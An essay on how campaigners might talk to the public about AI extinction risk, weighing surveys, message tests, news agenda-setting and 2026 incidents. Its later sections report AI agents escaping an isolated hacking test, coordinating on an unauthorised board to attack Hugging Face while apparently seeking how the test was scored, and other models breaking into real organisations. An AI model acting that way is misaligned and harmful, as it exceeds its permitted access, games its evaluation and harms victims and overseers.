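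Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found in 2014 that even modest dissent among scientists made Americans less supportive of environmental policies. News stories that quote both sides can also make it harder to see how much experts agree. In experiments that Derek Koehler published in 2016, people saw how many economists supported or opposed a policy. When they also read one comment from each side, they became worse at telling lopsided issues from evenly divided ones, even with the numbers in front of them.

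In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published an essay by Nate Soares arguing that AI could kill everyone, and the next day it published Marx's sceptical essay. Someone who read both would not learn how many experts hold each view, and most researchers in AI Impacts' survey would probably disagree with both authors.

Campaigners can accurately say that about half of the AI researchers who answered a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster from AI, and that most wanted more safety research. They can't honestly claim a 97% consensus on extinction through AI, or that most of the researchers wanted to slow down. If the climate research also holds for AI, an accurate statement of the survey results might make people a little more worried. It probably wouldn't make the issue much more salient, because most Americans already say they are worried.

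### Where the public is more worried than the experts

Researchers who compare experts with the public usually find that the public is more afraid of AI, although talk of expert warnings suggests the opposite. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts to rate 71 possible developments, such as "AI will destroy humanity". The averages below are on a scale from −100 to +100.

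| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | +25 | +13 |
| Risky | +19 | +35 |
| Useful | +15 | −5 |
| Good overall | −4 | −20 |

The public generally expected less to happen than the experts did, but thought AI more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the same among American voters. Brauner and colleagues recruited their experts partly through their own contacts, and most worked in Germany, so the table is weak evidence about the staff of American AI companies.

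Fear of AI may partly reflect a general dislike of it. Among the German public, those who saw more risk also saw much less benefit (a correlation of −0.64). The link was weaker among the experts (−0.30), so more of them saw AI as both risky and useful. Someone who dislikes AI in general may rate every bad outcome as fairly likely without having thought much about extinction.

Americans and AI experts also differ on the benefits of AI. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. However, more than half of each group had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly.

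The public may even be more willing to act than AI researchers are. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll from mid-September in which 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, and 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Only 34% of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey preferred a slower pace, let alone a pause, though they answered before the incidents of 2026.

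The exceptions are at the top of the industry and among people who follow the subject closely. The Forecasting Research Institute tracks predictions about AI, and the median expert on its panel expects much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies do. In spring 2026 the institute also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. A *Bloomberg* article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, calls the institute's surveys the best available attempt at an answer and concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are worryingly high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee at a Harvard talk on the subject put the chance at around 50% before the talk began. Campaigners who spend most of their time with such audiences could easily misjudge both the public and the researchers.

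### Whether there have been false alarms

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger and larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The Straits Times treats this as an early example of fear as marketing, since nothing happened "beyond stirring greater intrigue".

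The worry about GPT-2 itself looks like a mild false alarm. Two graduate students published a similar model that August and no wave of misuse followed, so OpenAI's caution probably didn't prevent much. But OpenAI had said nothing about extinction, and people later used stronger models for spam and fraud, the kind of misuse it had warned about.

The pause letter, by contrast, wasn't a false alarm. Its signatories didn't get the six-month pause they asked for, and no catastrophe followed, but they hadn't predicted one within that time. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking for six months isn't wrong if the patient keeps smoking and is still alive at the end. One can reasonably criticise the letter as premature, as Amodei does. People who remember only that famous scientists demanded an emergency stop may still count it as a false alarm.

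The *cry-wolf effect* is the idea that people stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. Most of what researchers know about it comes from weather warnings, and their results conflict. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. But in 2019 Jungkyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed over 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, where most tornado warnings are false, and found that the local rate of false alarms didn't predict whether people took shelter. People also had little idea what the rate was. Most of the South Carolina residents whom Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned said a false alarm about one hurricane in 1996 hadn't affected their decision about the next one.

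These studies suggest that two old episodes have done little to make the public ignore warnings about AI, especially since few people are likely to remember GPT-2. But the comparison with tornado warnings has limits. People in tornado country know that tornadoes exist, and sheltering in a cellar takes them half an hour. Slowing down AI would require a much larger sacrifice, and no one has ever seen the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent.

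Recent warnings could produce more obvious false alarms because some of them include dates. Suppose someone thinks Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk over ten years is as likely to be right as the view that there is no risk. After three uneventful years, she should still give his estimate a 49% chance of being right, because he would also have expected those years to pass safely. If she started out equally unsure about Williams's estimate of 70% within three years, three uneventful years without regulation or a slowdown should reduce her confidence in it to 23%.

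Giving a probability may also protect a warning from ridicule. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people used forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. They made better decisions and trusted the advice more when it came with the probability of freezing. An estimate only helps if journalists repeat it accurately. Hubinger spoke of extinction "within the next decade", meaning by 2036, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article says "this decade". Readers who remember the summary will think he was wrong several years before his prediction runs out.

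## Choosing what to say: extinction, jobs or children

A campaigner who knocks on Denise's door has perhaps half a minute before she loses interest. He can tell her that AI might kill everyone, that it might take her nephew's next job, or that a chatbot might talk a teenager into suicide. Campaigners who worry most about extinction disagree about whether to say so.

### Who argues for which message

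Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, want campaigners to start with present-day harms. They argue that extinction warnings have had years of publicity without producing a mass movement. People do care about work and children, and many see AI as one more thing that makes life less secure. A campaign that starts with these concerns could make the public care more about AI, and politicians under pressure might then pass laws that also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues take that risk seriously. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and others in AI safety, but they think such people are unusual.

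Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky did the opposite when they called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that a speaker who seems ashamed of the idea makes it look shameful to listeners. He also describes a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest thing the other guests would say was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could start in as little as three years.

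Soares thinks mild proposals can arouse suspicion. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. Legislators weakened it and the governor vetoed it. A friend who helped draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had never understood its purpose, because people who expect everyone to die don't usually ask for annual reports. He admits the episode is consistent with both explanations.

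His better evidence is the reaction to the book before it came out. He and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who liked it in private wouldn't say so in public. This is some evidence about how to brief an official, but almost none about how to talk to Denise, who hasn't agreed to read a book about extinction.

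The Existential Risk Observatory, a small nonprofit, wants more people to connect AI with extinction without being prompted. For *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, it asked 300 Americans online to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025, then to 34% after the incidents of summer 2026. Sampling error would not easily explain the last increase. The 34% figure itself is less trustworthy, and the Observatory doesn't find it very meaningful on its own, because some participants didn't take every question seriously and some answers were inconsistent.

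The Observatory believes that greater awareness makes regulation much more likely. It points out that people who are aware of the risk often support strong measures, such as a government-mandated pause. But some people who aren't aware support them too, so it's unclear how much difference awareness makes. In the poll that Jain describes, even people who thought extinction likely hardly ever put AI among their top two issues, which suggests that persuading people of the danger may not be enough.

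### The Seismic message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

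They used MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages in each, so the number of times an average message appeared is easy to work out:

showings per person = 15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3

showings in total = 15 × 4 × 1,063 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,540

The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) ÷ times shown

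A message that everyone always picks as best scores +1, and one that everyone always picks as worst scores −1. Here is an invented example, with messages and numbers that don't come from the test:

| Invented message | Shown | Picked best | Picked worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI could take your job" | 3,540 | 1,240 | 530 | +0.20 |
| "AI could end humanity" | 3,540 | 530 | 1,240 | −0.20 |

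If people chose at random, each message would be picked as best and as worst about 885 times each, and would score roughly zero. With this many showings, chance would rarely move a score by more than 0.02 or 0.03, so the gap in the example would be far too large to be an accident.

In the real test, jobs came first and existential risk last.

| Theme | Average result | Groups where it did relatively well |
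|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | High, with the least variation between messages | The same older group, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Mental health | Below average | Ages 35 to 44 |
| Inequality | Below average | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Ages 18 to 24, where it came fourth of six |

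A message's theme mattered more than its presentation. For jobs and children, stating the risk worked better than appealing to consensus or telling a story. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, so its low average doesn't come from one hostile part of the public.

### How much to infer from it

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". MaxDiff can't establish that. Each question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores must sum to zero, and some theme must come last even if all 18 messages would move people to act. Everyone in the test saw messages about AI, so the extinction messages can be compared only with other AI messages, not with seeing no message. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) has the same limitation. It used MaxDiff to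 rank issues, so AI's 30th place out of 40 doesn't show how many people care about it.

An average score can also hide a minority who strongly prefer a message. Suppose a quarter of people always picked an extinction message as best and half always picked it as worst. It would score −0.25, below a bland message that nobody picked as best or worst. A campaign that needs a few thousand volunteers might still do much better with the extinction message. This matters because Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise particular groups rather than the whole country. They broke the results down by age and other characteristics, but the people who would be moved by talk of extinction may not share an age or a party.

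The small number of messages is a bigger problem than the number of respondents. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled the whole theme's average down from zero. If one message can change the average that much, three extinction messages are too few to judge every possible extinction message, and asking another 10,000 people about the same three wouldn't help.

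The researchers are campaigners who wrote the messages to test a strategy they favour. I doubt they rigged the test, but someone who believes in blunt warnings might have written better ones.

People also said only what would move them, and people who feel moved don't always act. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a preregistered climate experiment in which some people read a letter from a future child. The letters stirred emotion but didn't get people to do more, and a child's letter had no meaningful advantage over one from an unspecified person in the future. The experiment tested only one set of letters on a different subject, but it's a reason not to assume that a message about children will lead people to act because it upsets them.

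In Seismic's own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Denise's nephew might agree that AI threatens his work and sign up for a plumbing course. The jobs theme won the test, but it may be a poor way to get people to contact their representatives, which was the test's purpose. Retraining is no answer to the harms participants raised when they talked about children. They repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

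### Message tests from 2026

The Seismic test predates the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and a newer study suggests that the timing matters. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that Engagious, a research firm, held in late July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reaction to each part of a message.

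In the July script, Engagious asked participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced that appeal with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

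This is the best evidence against the view that ordinary people can't engage with such a danger. It doesn't fully support Soares, though, because Engagious recommends starting with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving on to the Hugging Face story, future catastrophes and finally specific laws. The firm expected before it started that campaigners would need to begin with current concerns, and it doesn't report testing a script that began with extinction, so nobody knows whether the order helped.

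Engagious also changed other things between the rounds. It dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think this applied to them, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted in the new script that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Any of these changes could have contributed. The firm gives no figures for the size of the effect, and focus groups are usually too small to measure one well.

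A much larger survey points the same way, less directly. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, report what almost 6,200 Americans told the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI. Respondents said whether companies should face major fines or penalties in five situations:

| What the AI system does | Support for major penalties |
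|---|---|
| Convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gives instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | 69% |
| Causes a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gives a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Voters were as willing to punish a company for losing control of a system as for a teenager's death. This is consistent with the Seismic test, because people can want equal penalties for two things and still find one of them more compelling. The result suggests that the public will support strict rules even when the story doesn't involve a child or a lost job, although a power cut is far less severe than extinction.

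Toscano and Stone also showed people quotations without naming the speakers. About 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must cultivate "moral discernment", while 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI is against the working man. The Pope's statement may have drawn more agreement because it is harder to disagree with. In a randomised experiment in the same survey, hypothetical candidates of both parties gained support by favouring liability for harm to children. None of the candidates took a position on loss of control, so the experiment can't help in choosing between that issue and harm to children.

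An older experiment, reported in the master's dissertation *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, had the control group that MaxDiff lacks. In it, 1,200 Americans were randomly divided into four groups. Three read articles about existential risk from AI that differed in emotional tone, and the fourth was the control. Both fear and hope made people more likely than the control group to say they would look for information about the risks. The experiment tested many things at once, and it again measured intentions. But it suggests that an extinction message can be better than nothing, even if a message about jobs would work better.

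According to *UK Compass*, the strongest of five policy messages in a British dial test named who was responsible, the choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. Messages on any theme can follow this pattern, but many extinction warnings cover only what is at stake. Some of their poor results may be due to what they leave out rather than to the subject.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI scientist who rejects the extinction argument, mentions another British test in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. By his account, warnings about extinction largely failed, warnings about AI in warfare and environmental damage did better, and warnings about job loss and harm to children motivated people to act. He doesn't say who ran the test, so it is risky to treat it as independent confirmation of Seismic's result.

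The goals of the people who commission a message test also matter. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacks Blue Rose's AI survey as a messaging document for the Democratic Party, because the survey's stated purpose was to find rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". ITIF is a think tank that usually opposes strict technology regulation, so it has its own side to defend, but the complaint is fair. A message that helps win a seat in Ohio may not win support for a safety law, especially one that needs Republican votes.

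### What a longer conversation does

All these tests gave people a few sentences, a script or an article. Soares and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, tested the effect of an hour-long event there. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk on his book. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after.

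*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Those ranges were wide, though, and the average rose by only 6 points, from about 51% to 57%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer. They were told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which probably pushed the estimates up both times.

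| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers matter most to a campaigner, and none of them recoiled from the message. But the 60% was only nine of 15 people, all of whom had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title. They answered straight after the talk, when they may have felt some pressure to agree, and there was no control group. Kestin and Soares didn't ask what anyone did in the following weeks. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. I take the result as evidence that a blunt hour-long talk can persuade interested strangers, but not that it gets them to do anything.

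Canvassers talk to people who didn't choose the subject. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a volunteer for Alex Bores, a New York politician whose platform for Congress includes AI safety, says that about 90% of the voters who stopped to talk had the full conversation about AI. The volunteer had done around 160 hours of canvassing since 2020 and had never seen an issue catch on like this. It worked to tell voters that we "could lose control" of AI and that its makers don't know how it works. The volunteer didn't ask voters to rank extinction above unemployment, and thinks people lose motivation when the conversation is about everyone dying soon. The volunteer wants more talk of existential risk, but doesn't go nearly as far as Soares when discussing it.

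Readers of the post disagreed about what the voters had understood. One argued that most people hear "losing control of AI" as a complaint about companies, employers and governments using it on them. Another said that people do ask whether AI will take over the world, but take the threat to jobs more seriously. Campaigners can find out by asking voters what they think losing control would look like. Until someone does that systematically, a voter's agreement on the doorstep is weak evidence that they are thinking of extinction.

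A face-to-face survey in New York and New Jersey shows how easily people can misunderstand wording about AI. For *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, a volunteer surveyor and two friends questioned people on their doorsteps, in parks and on the street. Of the 96 who had an opinion on superhuman AI, only two wanted companies to develop it under current rules or as fast as possible. The surveyor lists many sources of bias, including having to guess which answer a rambling respondent meant. One question asked about voting for politicians who support "limits on developing more powerful AI". People who said they hated AI would answer that they were much *less* likely to vote for such politicians, apparently because they had caught only the last few words of the question, and a slogan can be misheard in the same way.

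### Whether worry about jobs leads to laws about control

If the everyday approach works and thousands of people like Denise's nephew push Congress to act, the resulting law may have nothing to do with losing control of AI. Toscano and Stone found that 76% of voters wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Those reports would be useful, but they wouldn't stop a swarm of agents from attacking anyone.

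Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could stall at age restrictions for chatbots or symbolic bans, and that the industry could respond by complaining of moral panic. They argue that a narrow scandal can still lead to broad laws if campaigners insist on them. Outrage over suicides, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this with how air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single political cause, "the environment", though they offer the comparison as a guide and not a prediction.

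How much would carry over depends on the law:

| Law | Help with present-day harms | Help with loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of layoffs caused by AI | Some, for workers | None |
| Age limits for chatbots | Some, for children | None |
| Liability for harm | Considerable | Some, though nobody can sue after extinction |
| Tests before release, with audits | Considerable, if they cover the harm | Some, if they also cover dangerous abilities and systems that companies use internally |
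| A way to shut systems down in a crisis | Little | Considerable, if it works |

A regulator set up to protect teenagers would at least have access to AI models and people who know how to test them. But a system could be safe for teenagers and still break out of a test environment. A law about products also might not cover a system that a company uses only to build its successor. The people who draft the bill decide whether it addresses such cases, and voters who support it to protect children won't notice if it doesn't.

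The table also suggests that children are a better starting point than jobs, even though jobs scored higher. Testing and liability can help both a worried parent and someone who fears losing control of AI. A law against loss of control would probably do little for Denise's nephew unless it slowed AI down in general. A complete stop might even hurt him. One commenter on the canvasser's post predicts that a stop would cause a recession, and that people who fear for their jobs would then stop siding with people who fear extinction.

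Participants in Engagious's July round supported all six policies the firm described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The six included government testing of AI systems for risks, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". This eases the dilemma, because a campaigner can start by talking about children and still ask for a kill switch. Conservatives liked specific measures of this kind better than "more regulation", so naming them would help.

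Agreeing in a focus group is easy, but a bill has to survive negotiations. If most of its supporters backed it to protect children, a legislator could drop the kill switch, keep the child protections and lose hardly any votes. Trippenbach and colleagues have no good answer beyond urging campaigners to keep pushing. Soares would say that only voters who understand the real danger will object when the kill switch disappears. He is probably right, but he still has to explain where those voters will come from, since few of the people who already expect extinction rank AI among their top concerns.

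### Leading with someone else's concern

Another question is whether a campaigner who fears extinction is being honest when they talk to Denise about her nephew. Andrew Ng says he respects people who sincerely warn of extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public for whatever message will turn people against AI. As an example of the harm this can do, he says oil companies spread exaggerated fears about the safety of nuclear power, and that the resulting reliance on dirtier energy led to millions of early deaths. Ng has built much of his career on AI and wants it to develop faster, but people who share none of his optimism can still dislike being told whatever message tested best.

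The objection is hardest to answer when a campaigner exaggerates. Ng claims that some companies blame AI for layoffs they made because they had hired too many people during the pandemic. A campaigner who repeats every such story because messages about jobs do well in tests may frighten the nephew out of a career that was safe.

But choosing which true thing to mention first isn't lying. A doctor who fears that a patient will get lung cancer may start with the price of cigarettes. Plenty of people who worry about extinction also worry about children and jobs. The comparison is imperfect because the patient knows that the doctor's job is to look after his health, while Denise can't tell why the stranger on her doorstep has come. If she later learns that his main concern was extinction, she may decide that the talk about her nephew was a trick. Most Americans already distrust the people who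 talk to them about AI.

Mentioning both dangers would avoid most of this and need not have much of a downside. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about extinction makes people take present-day harms less seriously, and Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the debate shouldn't be "either-or". A campaigner could tell Denise that chatbots have harmed teenagers, that a leading company lost control of its own agents in July, and that some researchers think a later failure could kill everyone. He could add that this last risk is why he volunteers. This would take about twenty seconds, and Denise would understand what she was signing if she then signed his petition.

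## Choosing the moment: news coverage, incidents and films

The campaigner on Denise's doorstep could tell her about a real attack, the one on Hugging Face, but a month earlier he would have had to ask her to imagine one. Many campaigners conclude that they should wait for an incident before speaking up, since expert warnings fade within days. The evidence from 2023 to 2026 mostly supports them, but many people didn't know about the attack until somebody told them, and one expert warning in September 2026 apparently reached most of the country.

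### How coverage makes an issue seem important

The classic evidence for agenda-setting comes from the American presidential campaign of 1968. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw describe interviews with 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who hadn't firmly decided how to vote. Interviewers asked them to name the key issues, regardless of what politicians were saying. The researchers also sorted the political stories in nine newspapers, magazines and evening newscasts by subject.

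The voters' priorities matched the coverage almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters who leaned towards a candidate had priorities closer to the news as a whole than to the news about him.

McCombs and Shaw warned that the correlation didn't prove the news had caused the voters' priorities. They compared coverage of only five main issues, so the correlation rests on very few data points. Voters and journalists could also have been reacting to the same events, especially the Vietnam War.

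Later researchers addressed some of these doubts. McCombs writes in an overview that the vast majority of comparisons give correlations of 0.50 or better, and that news magazine coverage across the 1960s had a correlation of 0.78 with answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem. G. Ray Funkhouser, who made the 1960s comparison, also found that coverage of several issues peaked before the problems themselves did, so people weren't simply responding to how bad things were. In experiments published in 1982, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues showed volunteers edited television newscasts for a week. Those who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defence came to rate defence as a more important problem.

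In a study of British coverage of AI in 2018, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford found that nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. That was before ChatGPT, and the share may be lower now. But if companies still prompt much of the coverage, a campaigner's warning has to compete with product launches even on the technology pages.

### The issue-attention cycle

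Issues usually don't stay in the news. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to most American domestic "crises" depends less on real conditions than on a regular cycle of rising interest and then boredom. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) call the cycle's five stages the best-recognised part of his theory. The right-hand column applies these stages to AI.

| Stage | What happens | What it could look like for AI |
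|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Experts and advocates worry, but most people pay little attention | Researchers discuss loss of control among themselves |
| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | A crisis brings the problem to mass attention, and people feel confident that somebody can solve it | An attack by AI agents leads to calls for a kill switch |
| Realising the cost | People learn what a solution would take, and support softens | A law would delay useful products, and opponents say China will get ahead |
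| Gradual decline | People get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over | A war or a recession fills the news |
| Post-problem | Interest stays low, with occasional revivals | A regulator carries on working, and few people think about it |

Cahn quotes Downs's description of the last stage as "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest". An issue at this stage differs from one that never drew attention, because agencies and laws created during the period of enthusiasm may survive. The Environmental Protection Agency opened in 1970, when Americans were becoming concerned about pollution, and it continued to operate after most of them had turned their attention elsewhere.

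American opinion in September 2026 looked like the second stage. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 55% thought slower AI development would be a good thing and only 13% thought it would be bad. When asked to choose, 73% preferred developing AI safely and 23% preferred keeping a lead over other countries. Few respondents had had to give anything up for AI safety yet. If Downs is right, some of this support will weaken when a bill requires visible sacrifices, so campaigners can't assume it will last.

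Downs's cycle is more useful as a warning than as a forecast, because he let the length of the stages vary from issue to issue, so almost any rise and fall in attention fits. Critics have also objected that he proposed too many stages and neglected how new institutions can keep attention alive. AI doesn't fit the cycle very neatly either, because the public has discovered it several times, first with ChatGPT, then with the chatbot suicides, and then with the attack of July 2026.

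*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found that government organisations are most active when public concern about an issue peaks or immediately afterwards. A campaigner who starts drafting proposals when the headlines appear may therefore finish too late.

### Why most statements fade and incidents can last

On the day the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in May 2023, the news was that famous people had signed it. The next day, reporters could ask critics for their reactions. After that, they had little left to report, because the signatories hadn't asked for a specific measure that a legislature could pass or reject. Reporters couldn't run the story again in August just because the statement was still true.

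An incident that harms someone can supply new stories for months. At first nobody knows exactly how it happened, so reporters can follow the search for a cause and the argument about blame. Later they can cover lawsuits, hearings or a second incident. This coverage doesn't depend on campaigners persuading editors that the subject matters.

In political science, a *focusing event* is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term to sudden, fairly rare, harmful events that affect a particular place or group and that officials and the public learn about at nearly the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he studied natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most changed which issues dominated the agenda among people working on that kind of policy. They could also mobilize interest groups, which often tried to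 expand or contain the issue.

This finding concerns people who already work on the subject. An event can reorder the priorities of AI policy advisers in Washington without affecting Denise's.

People can also disagree about what an event means. In a 2019 conference paper, Birkland questioned his own earlier assumption that having a definite time and place makes an event's causes and solutions less ambiguous. After an AI system escapes from a test, a security engineer may see a badly built test environment and ask for better isolation, a lawyer may see negligence and ask for liability, and Nate Soares may see an early sign of the end of human control and ask for an international ban.

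### Search data after warnings and after deaths

Trippenbach and colleagues compared the two kinds of news using Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Their charts show a peak in searches for "AI extinction" in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, so the statement did make some people curious. The interest didn't last, and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November made little difference.

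Searches for "AI suicide" rose on three occasions: in April 2023, after news of a man's death in Belgium; in October 2024, after news of Sewell Setzer's death; and in August 2025, after news of Adam Raine's death. That month, searches for "AI regulation" also rose clearly for the first time. A smaller rise in searches for "AI extinction" at the same time seems to have been a side effect of the suicide story.

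Trippenbach and colleagues take this as support for talking about present-day harms, which is partly fair. But two earlier deaths had not produced a comparable rise in searches for regulation, so a tragedy isn't enough by itself. Raine had been using ChatGPT, which was very widely known, and by 2025 more legislators were working on AI. Either could explain the difference, as could something else.

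The charts also make the earlier interest look smaller than it was. Google sets the highest point on a chart to 100 and scales everything else to match, without giving the number of searches. Next to a very large spike in "AI suicide", thousands of searches for "AI regulation" could therefore look like almost none. The data end in September 2025, so they can't establish that interest in regulation lasted longer than interest in extinction had. The researchers call search data volatile and say such data don't necessarily predict sustained mobilisation.

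### The summer of 2026

The incidents of 2026 were a better test because they involved the kind of failure experts had warned about. The main one unfolded over six weeks, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and coverage in Fortune, both from August 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | AI agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
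| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports |

The agents were taking a test of their hacking abilities and should have been isolated from each other and from the internet. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

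Anthropic had a problem similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

It is hard to think of a non-fatal event more relevant to campaigners worried about loss of control than the attack Hugging Face disclosed. Yet most participants had not heard of it when Engagious held its second round of focus groups on 13 and 20 August, at least four weeks after the disclosure. The firm was already rewriting its script when the full story came out, and it had not expected to need a real example to make catastrophic risks plausible.

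The attack lacked much of what usually brings a focusing event to the wider public's attention. Its direct victim was a company that few people outside the technology industry know. There was no wreckage to film, and the most striking details came out six weeks later, whereas an oil spill can be on television the same evening.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, provides an unusually good baseline, mostly from before the attack. It surveyed about 1,300 American adults in February and March and again from 16 June to 19 July, with 1,241 taking part both times. The last interviews overlapped with the attack and its disclosure, but they ended the day before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was essentially unchanged, at 78% the first time and 76% the second. But opposition to new data centres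 in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, more than sampling error can plausibly explain. People may find it easier to form a view on a building near their home than on a model in a laboratory.

On 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei called for a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults over the four days to 20 September, 69% said they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown.

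If that figure is even roughly right, a statement by experts reached far more people in a week than the attack had in a month. The comparison is rough, because a handful of focus groups can't represent the country, and people tend to say yes when a pollster asks whether they have followed something important. Still, it counts against the rule that only incidents make news. Amodei's essay was partly an event itself, because it was a surprising statement about a recent event. Unlike in earlier letters, the head of a leading company was asking his own industry to slow down, his main rival agreed with him in public, and he started from a real attack.

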